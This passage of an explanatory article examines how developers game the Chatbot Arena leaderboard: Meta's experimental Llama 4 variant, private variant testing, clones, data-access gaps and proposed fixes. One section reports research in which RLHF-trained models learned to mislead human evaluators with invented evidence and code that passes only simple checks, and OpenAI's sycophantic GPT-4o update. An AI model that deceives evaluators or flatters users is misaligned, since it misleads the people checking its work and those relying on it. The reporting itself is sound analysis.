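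A developer can also benefit from the data without training on it directly. It might use the mix of prompts to decide how much mathematics or casual conversation to include in its training data, or generate artificial examples that resemble the real ones.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case is Meta's. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 for it on Arena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that this was above the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was first. But the score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one Meta had released to the public.

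People who tried the released model soon noticed that it gave more concise answers and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Some testers got worse results than they expected even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended.

Arena responded within days. In a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, it wrote that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, with the prompts, replies and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the experimental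 version's replies as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

Arena also put the released model into battles. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, thirty places below the experimental version.

That drop does not measure the effect of style alone. Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If the two Mavericks had differed only in length and formatting, it would probably have fallen much closer to the released model's place. Emoji and a friendly tone, which the standard adjustment left out, may account for some of the remaining gap. The experimental version's answers may also have had better content. The Decoder added that many models' scores were close together.

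Other tests suggest that Maverick was a respectable model, though not the second-best in the world. It scored 49 points, later revised to 50, on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, while the leading model in the comparison, DeepSeek V3, scored 53. It did much worse on a test of understanding long stories. When the text was 120,000 tokens long, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena's voters had little chance of discovering that weakness because Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English, according to Singh and colleagues.

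Meta said that it had built the experimental version to explore "chat optimisation" and had never hidden it. The announcement supports part of this defence, because in the text Willison quotes, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". But a reader who saw the score in Maverick's launch announcement could easily assume that the downloadable model would perform about as well.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on early problems at the services running the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. His denial did not rule out tuning a model to voters' tastes, which a developer can do without seeing any test questions in advance.

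Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account in an interview with the *Financial Times*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, from January 2026, quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he also said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the generative AI group.

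LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but he said he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to found a company based on a rival approach to AI. His statement fits the public record on Arena, where the model Meta advertised differed from the one it released, but it doesn't show how Meta tuned the experimental version or how many rating points the tuning added.

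### Cases at other developers

Evidence about other companies is thinner. In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported that contractors had worked on projects to raise the coding rank of xAI's Grok 3 model. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a seller of AI certifications, the contractors allegedly worked through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and supplied prompts resembling WebDev Arena tasks. Critics called this "hillclimbing", a step-by-step effort to raise one score. Arena's chief executive replied that using contractors to collect data was a normal part of developing a model.

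Arena's WebDev Arena leaderboard ranks models on building web pages. A visitor describes a page, two models write the code, and the visitor votes after seeing both pages run. Willison tried it at its launch in December 2024 and found that it tested a narrow set of web technologies. He asked for a page without React, a popular programming library, but both models used React because the site's hidden instructions required it.

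A developer could therefore gain a lot by training its model on React pages. The training would also teach the model something useful, since a page that doesn't run is unlikely to win many votes. To find out whether xAI's efforts improved Grok's programming in general or only its results on WebDev Arena, someone would have to test it on other kinds of programming before and after those efforts.

A poor score on another test does not prove that a developer tuned a model for votes. In January 2025 Codestral 25.01, a coding model from the French company Mistral, tied for first on Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two suggested completions of their code. On the Aider Polyglot programming test it scored 11%, compared with 48% for DeepSeek V3 and 62% for OpenAI's o1. Completing a line of code is a different task from solving a whole programming exercise, and a model can be good at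 one and poor at the other.

Some observers suspect tuning because a ranking contradicts their own experience. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked first by a wide margin, while Claude 3.5, which he liked, ranked much lower. Karpathy also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. His tastes may differ from the crowd's. Claude's plainer replies, which lost it votes according to the style-control results from 2024, may also explain its lower rank.

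A model can also rise on a leaderboard without more decoration. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025 and listed "fewer emojis" among the changes, along with better coding and closer attention to instructions. The updated model reached second place on Arena, so other improvements can evidently outweigh voters' fondness for emoji.

### Who gets the data

If knowing voters' tastes helps developers climb the leaderboard, developers who see more battles have an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of Arena's data from the battles its models had played.

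| Group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including OpenAI's and Google's | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Meta and Anthropic together received 23.2% of the traffic, and adding OpenAI and Google brings the total to 62.8%. That total was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit groups such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. Two developers can hold the same prompt if their models met in a battle, since these are shares of traffic.

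Much of the gap came from how often Arena showed each model. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in at most 3.3%. Developers that tested more models privately also collected more prompts.

LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because LMArena counted models such as Llama, whose finished weights anyone can download, while Singh and colleagues listed those separately. Their two open categories add up to 38.6%.

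Old prompts are useful to a developer partly because users send some of them again, and the developer can prepare for those. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Since most prompts did not return, the data is probably more useful for showing what kinds of question people ask.

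The mix of prompts changes over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a developer with recent data knows more about next month's voters than one relying on an old public release.

### What training on Arena data achieved

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such data. They took an unfinished Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, and fine-tuned three copies. Arena material made up none of the first copy's training data, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each copy was trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples.

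Each copy then answered the 500 ArenaHard prompts. A version of GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished Meta model of similar size. To test general knowledge, Singh and colleagues also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
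| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. On the usual rating scale, the first copy trailed the Llama model by 205 points, and the third was almost level with it. Three-quarters of the rating gain came with the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena rejected the idea that a developer could expect a similar gain on the live leaderboard, pointing out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The objection is sound because a judge such as GPT-4o has its own biases, and the Arena data may have taught the model to suit them. The 98.6% correlation shows that models which do well on ArenaHard tend to do well on Arena, but a developer that trains specifically for ArenaHard-style prompts could still raise one score much more than the other.

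It is also unclear how much of the improvement was superficial. An unfinished model can make large gains more easily because it still has to learn how to hold a conversation. Arena's prompts are good practice for this, and fine-tuning on strong replies could teach better explanations as well as a more popular style. MMLU would not measure much of that improvement, since it mostly tests whether the model can pick the right answer.

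The experiment does show that, with the amount of training held fixed, data from Arena prepared the model for Arena-like questions much better than Cohere's general collection did. Developers with more Arena data therefore have an advantage, at least when an AI model is the judge. A leading company's model should gain less than 205 points, because it has already learned most of what the experimental model lacked. But scores at the top of the leaderboard are so close that even a tenth of 205 points could move a model up several places.

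### When approval and accuracy part ways

Arena's leaders defended this kind of preparation in the statement that The Decoder quoted, calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences". LMArena also argued that a model's score can't rise much unless the model itself improves substantially.

There is a good case for the first claim, because votes from millions of people are probably a better guide to what users want than the opinions of a developer's staff. If voters prefer clear explanations and a developer trains its model to give them, users benefit. The second claim is harder to defend unless "improvement" means winning more votes. The crowd in Wu and Aji's experiment rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones, so a developer could have won its votes with longer, less accurate answers.

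Training on approval can even teach a model to hide its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward based on people's judgments. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem.

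After the training, the models persuaded more people that their answers were right but did not get more answers right. The share of wrong answers people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. In the reading task, the trained models sometimes invented supporting evidence or built a consistent argument for the wrong answer. In the programming task, some of their programs passed the simple checks a person would write but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but the training had rewarded wrong answers that people didn't catch.

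Wen and colleagues tested 2024 models on two difficult tasks, and current models make fewer mistakes on both. The mechanism still applies wherever the person giving approval can't check the answer, and Arena's voters usually put less effort into checking than the study's participants did. The study did not measure leaderboard votes, so we can't infer from it how often a persuasive error decides a battle.

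A related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of its release in April 2025. The model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The episode shows that a developer can follow real users' approval and end up with a model it judges to be worse, although the ratings in this case came from ChatGPT's own users rather than from a leaderboard.

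### When competition rewards tuning

A developer may dislike tuning for votes and still feel that it has to, because its rivals might. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed this problem with game theory. In their model, every developer has a model with a fixed underlying capability, θ, and chooses how much effort, *e*, to spend on tuning for the test. Both raise the score. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort:

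payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

Chen and colleagues proved that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would want to change its own while the others kept theirs.

An invented example shows why. Developer A's untuned model scores 100 and developer B's scores 98. First place is worth 10 units of money, second place is worth nothing, and each extra point from tuning costs 1 unit. If neither tunes, B can spend slightly more than 2 units to overtake A and win 10. A then has reason to tune a little too, and they keep outbidding each other until one finds first place too expensive. The winner then cuts back the tuning it no longer needs, and its rival can profitably overtake it again, so no pair of choices leaves both developers satisfied.

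If first place were worth only 1 unit, the contest would reach a stable outcome, because B would have to spend more than the prize to win it. Neither developer would tune, and the better model would stay ahead. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that when a stable outcome exists, it ranks the models by capability. A developer therefore gains from tuning when it spends less than the reward for passing the next model, which is most likely when models are close together and a high rank is valuable.

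The top place on Arena has sometimes changed hands as this analysis would lead us to expect. Willison recorded that in November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place, a new version of GPT-4o displaced it within days, and Google regained the lead with another experimental model dated 21 November. Google described gains in coding, reasoning and vision, so the companies may have been competing on capability, tuning or both.

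Chen and colleagues propose a remedy they call tune-before-test. Before the evaluation, the organiser trains every model on the same small amount of material for the task, so that further training brings little benefit. In a trial with five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the organiser trained each model for 3,000 steps. A developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this method produces a single stable outcome in which nobody does extra tuning and capability determines the ranking.

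The remedy suits a fixed test of downloadable models better than Arena. Arena would need permission to train companies' private models, and visitors would vote on versions that no customer could use. The theory also assumes that capability is fixed and that tuning has no value outside the test, but training on people's preferences can make a chatbot more useful.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers who care about their average chance of beating rivals instead of their exact rank, and who divide their spending among several abilities, such as mathematics and creative writing. A slightly better model wins slightly more battles, so narrowly passing a rival brings no sudden jump in reward. A stable outcome exists if returns to further spending fall quickly enough. It can disappear if the judging becomes so sensitive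 that a tiny advantage wins nearly every battle, which makes the competition similar to Chen and colleagues' contest for rank.

Presentation could count as one more ability in this framework. A developer that wants the most votes for its money should then spend on presentation as long as the next dollar gains more votes there than in reasoning or knowledge. Presentation is most likely to have this advantage early on, when a few changes to training can fix an unpopular style. Once the style suits most voters, further polishing gains fewer votes, and capability becomes the better investment.

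Raman and colleagues compared their theory with Arena ratings of 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. Being an extra 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next leading model, after adjusting for noise in the ratings. Yet developers still had different strengths. Google's and Meta's models, for example, tended to do relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and less well in coding and mathematics.

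Developers may have achieved these results by studying the leaderboard and working on their weak spots, or by fixing the same weaknesses because customers complained. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement. Because their ratings come from votes, they also can't tell whether a model became better at mathematics or better at presenting it attractively.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first-placed and twentieth-placed models shrank by 61%. If the models are about evenly spaced, the same small gain in points now moves a developer past roughly two and a half times as many rivals as in 2024.

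But each of those places may be worth less than before. Raman and colleagues also examined OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Usage there became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026, as the effective number of models in use, a measure that gives more weight to popular ones, rose 2.4-fold. Models within 150 rating points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but they evidently spread their usage well beyond the top-ranked models, which gives developers less reason to spend heavily on tuning for a few extra places.

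## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can win votes without first working out what voters like. It can train several versions of a model, enter them all in battles under code names, and release whichever scores highest. That version may have scored well because voters prefer it, or because it was lucky in its opponents, prompts and voters. Luck usually affects the score less than real differences between the versions do, and its effect doesn't last.

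### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer enters several identical copies of one model, each copy gets a slightly different rating because it faces different opponents, prompts and voters. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out across all the copies, but if the developer reports only the highest rating, good luck has usually raised it.

To see why, let F(x) be the chance that a single copy scores below x. The best of N copies scores below x only if every copy does. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance of that is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to reach a given level, so its average is higher. Singh and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of scores with some randomness.

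If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N scores exceeds the true rating by an average of σ × e(N), where:

e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The formula weights each possible score by the chance that one copy gets that score and all the others get less. Some values are:

| Number of copies, N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
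|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(N) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The best score among ten copies of a model is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. Forty more copies add only 0.71, so the first few extra entries matter most. Singh and colleagues estimate this average excess for N copies, e(N), with a common approximation, √(2 ln N), which is accurate only when N is extremely large. For 50 copies it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, about a quarter too high.

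### Luck fades, but popularity lasts

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that after *n* battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. If a developer tests 50 identical models and reports the best score, it gains:

6.3 × 2.25 ≈ 14 points

Near the top of Arena's table in March 2026, that would have been worth four or five places.

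This gain fades as people vote on the released model, because the developer has not selected the new votes for lucky results. It disappears at once if the leaderboard counts only the new votes. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the gain shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. About 7 of the 14 points remain after another 3,000 votes, and about a point and a half after another 27,000.

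Now suppose the variants really differ. The developer may have trained them on different data or given them different tones, so that their true ratings are spread around the average with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the developer could measure those ratings perfectly, the best of ten would on average beat a typical variant by:

30 × 1.54 ≈ 46 points

Measurement error hardly changes the result. With 3,000 votes on each variant, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(30² + 6.3²), or 30.7 points, and the best of ten appears to be 47 points above average. About 45 of those points are real, so a new round of votes would remove only the two that come from luck.

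The lasting gain shows that voters prefer the chosen variant, but it doesn't show why they prefer it. The test helped the developer find its most capable model if voters noticed that the variant's answers were more accurate, but if they liked its tone, the developer has tuned its model's style by trial and error.

The 46-point gain is also measured against a variant picked at random. Most developers run their own tests before choosing, and if those tests already identify a version voters will like, private battles add less. A developer's advantage also depends on its rivals. If every developer tests ten equally varied versions, they all gain about the same and the order hardly changes. A developer that tests 27 while its rival tests three has an advantage of 1.15 standard deviations, which is 7 points if the versions are identical and 35 points if they differ as much as in the example.

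### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues began their investigation after Cohere noticed that its open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. They tried to count those variants from outside Arena.

Arena leaves private models out of the data it publishes, so researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025, their script ran 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It asked the models to identify themselves, then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

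The script found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and xAI and Reka had one each. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories, and the script did not identify who had made 14 of the variants.

These counts are estimates, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own origins. Several of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. The attribution to Meta is based on only one to four replies each for seven of the 27 variants, though on more than 20 each for most of the others. The study also coincided with a major launch by Meta, which may not test so many more variants than its rivals at other times. But in its published reply, LMArena did not dispute the numbers. Private testing was clearly common, since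 LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

Private testing also gives developers more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena showed new models more often, so a large batch of private variants left fewer battles for public models.

### How much the variants gained

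Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew to 50. They report inconsistent gains, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main discussion and an appendix. Under the exact formula, the larger gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the smaller gain about 27. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since LMArena's reply refers to an "original plot" that showed it.

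Neither figure measures what happened on Arena. LMArena correctly objected that the result depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues chose to put in. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants and pick the best. This can happen, but how often depends on how much real variants differ.

Two live tests from March 2025 give some idea of how far apart identical or similar models can score. Both used Cohere's Aya Vision models, which handle images as well as text. In the first, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the smaller model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. In the second, they entered two versions of the larger model that had both been candidates for release, each slightly better on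 different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores differed about as much as chance predicts. Their confidence intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two copies measured that imprecisely would differ by 12 points on average, and by at least 17 about a quarter of the time. LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues had reported these scores without the overlapping confidence intervals, which the published paper includes.

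The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to explain by chance. Their intervals also overlapped slightly, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. Given the intervals in the paper, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally popular. One pair is not enough to estimate how much variants usually differ, but it suggests that a developer choosing between two good candidates can gain more from a real difference in popularity than from luck.

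### Arena's reply

LMArena's answer on luck is largely right. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that used real Arena data and entered identical models many times. With 50 tests and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. The formula above gives 14, so the two sides disagree very little about identical models.

LMArena also argued that this small bias falls to zero as new votes arrive. But developers advertise their scores at launch, before many of those votes come in. LMArena acknowledged that it had been listing models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, including votes cast during testing. With 2,000 votes, the standard error is 7.8 points, so the best of 27 identical models would have launched with a score about 16 points too high.

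The more serious disagreement is about variants that differ. Singh and colleagues call the gain from choosing among them a selection bias that never disappears. LMArena replied that helping to choose the best model "is part of a benchmark's job". LMArena has the better statistical argument, because if voters really prefer one version by 45 points, a ranking of preferences should put it 45 points higher.

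The competition may still be unfair, because a developer with the money to train 27 versions has more chances to find a popular one than a university with a single model.

LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any developer could submit as many variants as it liked while there was capacity, and The Decoder reported the same policy. LMArena also said that larger companies tested more because they built more models, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

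This is a good answer to the charge that Arena refused access, but a weaker one to the charge that few developers knew they had it. Cohere tested no private variants until its team learned about the practice, and its tests in early 2025 were part of the study. LMArena pointed out that its rules had been public since March 2024. The rules LMSYS (2024) published that month did describe anonymous testing of an unreleased model, with results visible only to its developer. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

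Arena also stressed that it ranked only the model a developer released and did not publish the highest score from private testing. This stops a developer from advertising the score of a variant it never releases, but the developer can still release the variant that scored highest. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, criticised Arena's early responses for avoiding this point. He asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. If all of them had scored well, the developer probably had a strong family of models, but if one had scored far above the rest, readers could suspect luck or a style that pleased voters.

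Singh and colleagues presented the private-testing findings again in their slides for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later in 2025. The evidence supports their claims that developers used private testing unequally and kept the losing scores hidden, but it does not support a typical gain of 100 points.

### Clones as lottery tickets

A developer can also publicly list several copies of the same model on the leaderboard, hoping that one ranks high by chance. Hays and colleagues, who studied this strategy, call the copies clones and assume that a developer's benefit depends only on the rank of its best entry.

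A clone affects the ranking in two ways. It gives its developer another chance at a high rating, because it receives its own votes and may be luckier than the original. It also changes the opponents that other models face, which can slightly raise or lower their ratings. Hays and colleagues proved that the first effect is larger if there are enough models and votes, and if the original has a reasonable chance of winning a leaderboard its developer cares about but is not certain to win. Their proof assumes that people vote exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the problem would remain even with ideal voters.

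If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

For a more realistic estimate, Hays and colleagues simulated new votes with and without clones, treating the ratings Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. A single clone moved some models up seven or more places. The largest average gains, about eight places for some models, were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where the typical pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes. They were also small for the best and worst models, which have fewer close rivals.

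Clones help most in the crowded middle of specialised leaderboards. These results don't mean that a clone would take a typical model to first place.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to submit a ranking of its own models. The leaderboard calculates ratings from the votes as usual, then lowers any model that scored above one its developer ranked higher. The lowered model receives the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it.

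Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, A and B, whose true rating is 1400. The votes give A 1394 and B 1406. Under the usual method, the developer's best score is 1406. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the result depends on the ranking it submitted:

| Developer's ranking | Final score of A | Final score of B | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 1394 | 1394 | 1394 |
| B above A | 1394 | 1406 | 1406 |

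Because the copies are identical, the developer can only guess which will be luckier. It guesses wrong half the time, so the score of the copy it picks averages 1400, the same as if it had entered only one. Arena would not need to identify clones, which a developer could disguise with a few small changes.

In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all the benefit of cloning, though some models could still gain about two places through the new-competitor effect. It also made the overall ranking more accurate when developers ranked their own models correctly. Accuracy still improved when developers made moderate mistakes, but not when the mistakes were very large.

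A developer may also have a reason to submit a false ranking. Suppose its closed model C has a true rating of 1410 and its open-weight model D has a true rating of 1400. Neither can win overall, but D might win the ranking of open-weight models. If the developer truthfully ranks C first and C scores only 1392 by chance, the rule lowers D to 1392 as well. The developer can protect D by ranking it first. But then, if both models score their true ratings, the rule lowers C from 1410 to 1400, and the public sees a less accurate rating for C.

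Hays and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The leaderboard could apply a developer's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that a false ranking would matter less as votes accumulated. Or it could apply the rule separately within each leaderboard, so that C's score could not affect D's among open-weight models. A developer would then have no reason to misreport, but two models could appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

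A developer could still cheat on a leaderboard that continuously accepts new models by entering a clone, waiting for the result, and then entering another clone and ranking it above the first. If it repeated this until a clone scored well by chance, it would keep the advantage that the rule was meant to remove. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank would also do little to reduce the lasting gain from private testing. A developer could test ten versions privately, release the most popular one and truthfully rank it first. Hays and colleagues even recommend private testing so that developers can learn how to rank their own models. They agree with LMArena that luck in private testing brings no benefit if the public rating uses only new votes.

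### Correcting the winner's score

Luck affects the top of a leaderboard even if every developer enters only one model and hides nothing. When many models are close together, first place tends to go to one whose score is too high by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In November 2026, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, published a correction for benchmarks that give every model the same tasks. It estimates the bias by repeating the competition on random samples of those tasks:

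1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats. With 500 tasks, the sample contains 268.
2. Rank the models by their scores on the sample.
3. Compare the winner's score on the sample with the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Reduce the average to allow for the full benchmark having more tasks than the sample, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

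The samples are smaller than the benchmark because the usual method of drawing full-size samples can fail when several models are almost tied. The same procedure also shows how often each model would finish second, third and so on.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems, two entries tied for first with 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 improvements that set a new record on the test in 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group that the test could not reliably rank. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

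The method was checked by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

Arena could not use this method unchanged, because its voters choose their own prompts and each battle involves only two models. It would have to resample battles instead of tasks and refit the ratings each time. Even then, the correction would cover only models on the public list, so if a developer tested 27 variants and withdrew 26, it would treat the remaining one as a single entry. Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting and repeated submissions can add further bias.

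### How Arena's rules have changed

The 2024 rules let Arena keep an unreleased model in battles until its rating settled or its developer withdrew it. Arena then sent the developer the rating and up to 20% of the votes. If the developer released the model during the test, Arena switched at once to its process for public models.

After the dispute over Llama 4 in April 2025, LMArena promised to update its policies (Willison, 2025). A few weeks later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, it proposed marking a model's score as provisional until 2,000 people had voted after the model's release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The ten-model threshold was generous, since the highest score among ten identical models with 2,000 votes each is already about 12 points too high.

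By the middle of 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed several variants per developer. It also committed LMArena to publishing a list of retired models from June and, from July, all the votes behind the public ranking. It did not yet include the provisional label.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* (the version available in October 2026), goes further by marking a score as preliminary if any of its votes date from before the model's release. The label no longer depends on how many variants the developer tested, and it stays until the model has enough new votes. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the old votes are then removed from the calculation. If they are kept, the score will still partly reflect luck.

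Arena sometimes restricts a score to recent votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena gave no reason in the entry, so the change may be unrelated to private testing.

Other rules are meant to prevent the kind of switch that caused trouble with Llama 4. A developer can get a preliminary score for a model available only on Arena, but it must publicly commit to a general release within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

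Some smaller changes came between April and October 2026. The April version let developers choose a system prompt, standing instructions that could make a model behave differently in battles than it does for customers. The October version no longer mentions that option. It also limits the leaderboard to models that come from their original developers and are available worldwide.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more than this:

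| Demand | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested and forbid withdrawals | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena shares the results only with them |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Several variants allowed, subject to the system's capacity, with no stated number |
| Disclose how many variants a developer tested before launch | No requirement |
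| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire any model and gives examples of reasons, but sets no shares |
| Choose the battles that would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has met the last demand and part of the one about choosing battles. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, so one that is good at coding can't benefit if users later ask more coding questions. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

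There are reasonable grounds for rejecting some of the other demands. Publishing every score would reveal unfinished products, and developers might respond by testing less on Arena and more in private studies. A limit of three variants would also make it harder for developers to find out what users want. However, private testing takes up battles that public models could use. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so unreleased models could appear in as many as 80%.

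Arena seems to have less reason to withhold the number of variants a developer tested, which would reveal little about an unfinished product. Its preliminary label looks the same whatever that number is. With the minimum of 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If the developer tested only one version, readers could take the preliminary score at face value, within its margin of error, but if the developer picked the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, the score would be about 22 points too high on average.

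## Publicity and the recruitment of friendly voters

Private tests on Arena rarely stay private for long. Visitors see a model's code name after they vote, and many post its replies online and try to guess who made it. The model may already have a following by the time its developer announces it.

Publicity can change a model's ranking on Arena, though not in the way it sways shoppers, because voters don't see a brand when they choose. A launch may bring in voters with different tastes, or prompt people to ask the kinds of question the new model handles best. It can also teach people to recognise the model by how it writes. A high published rank is itself news and brings the model more attention.

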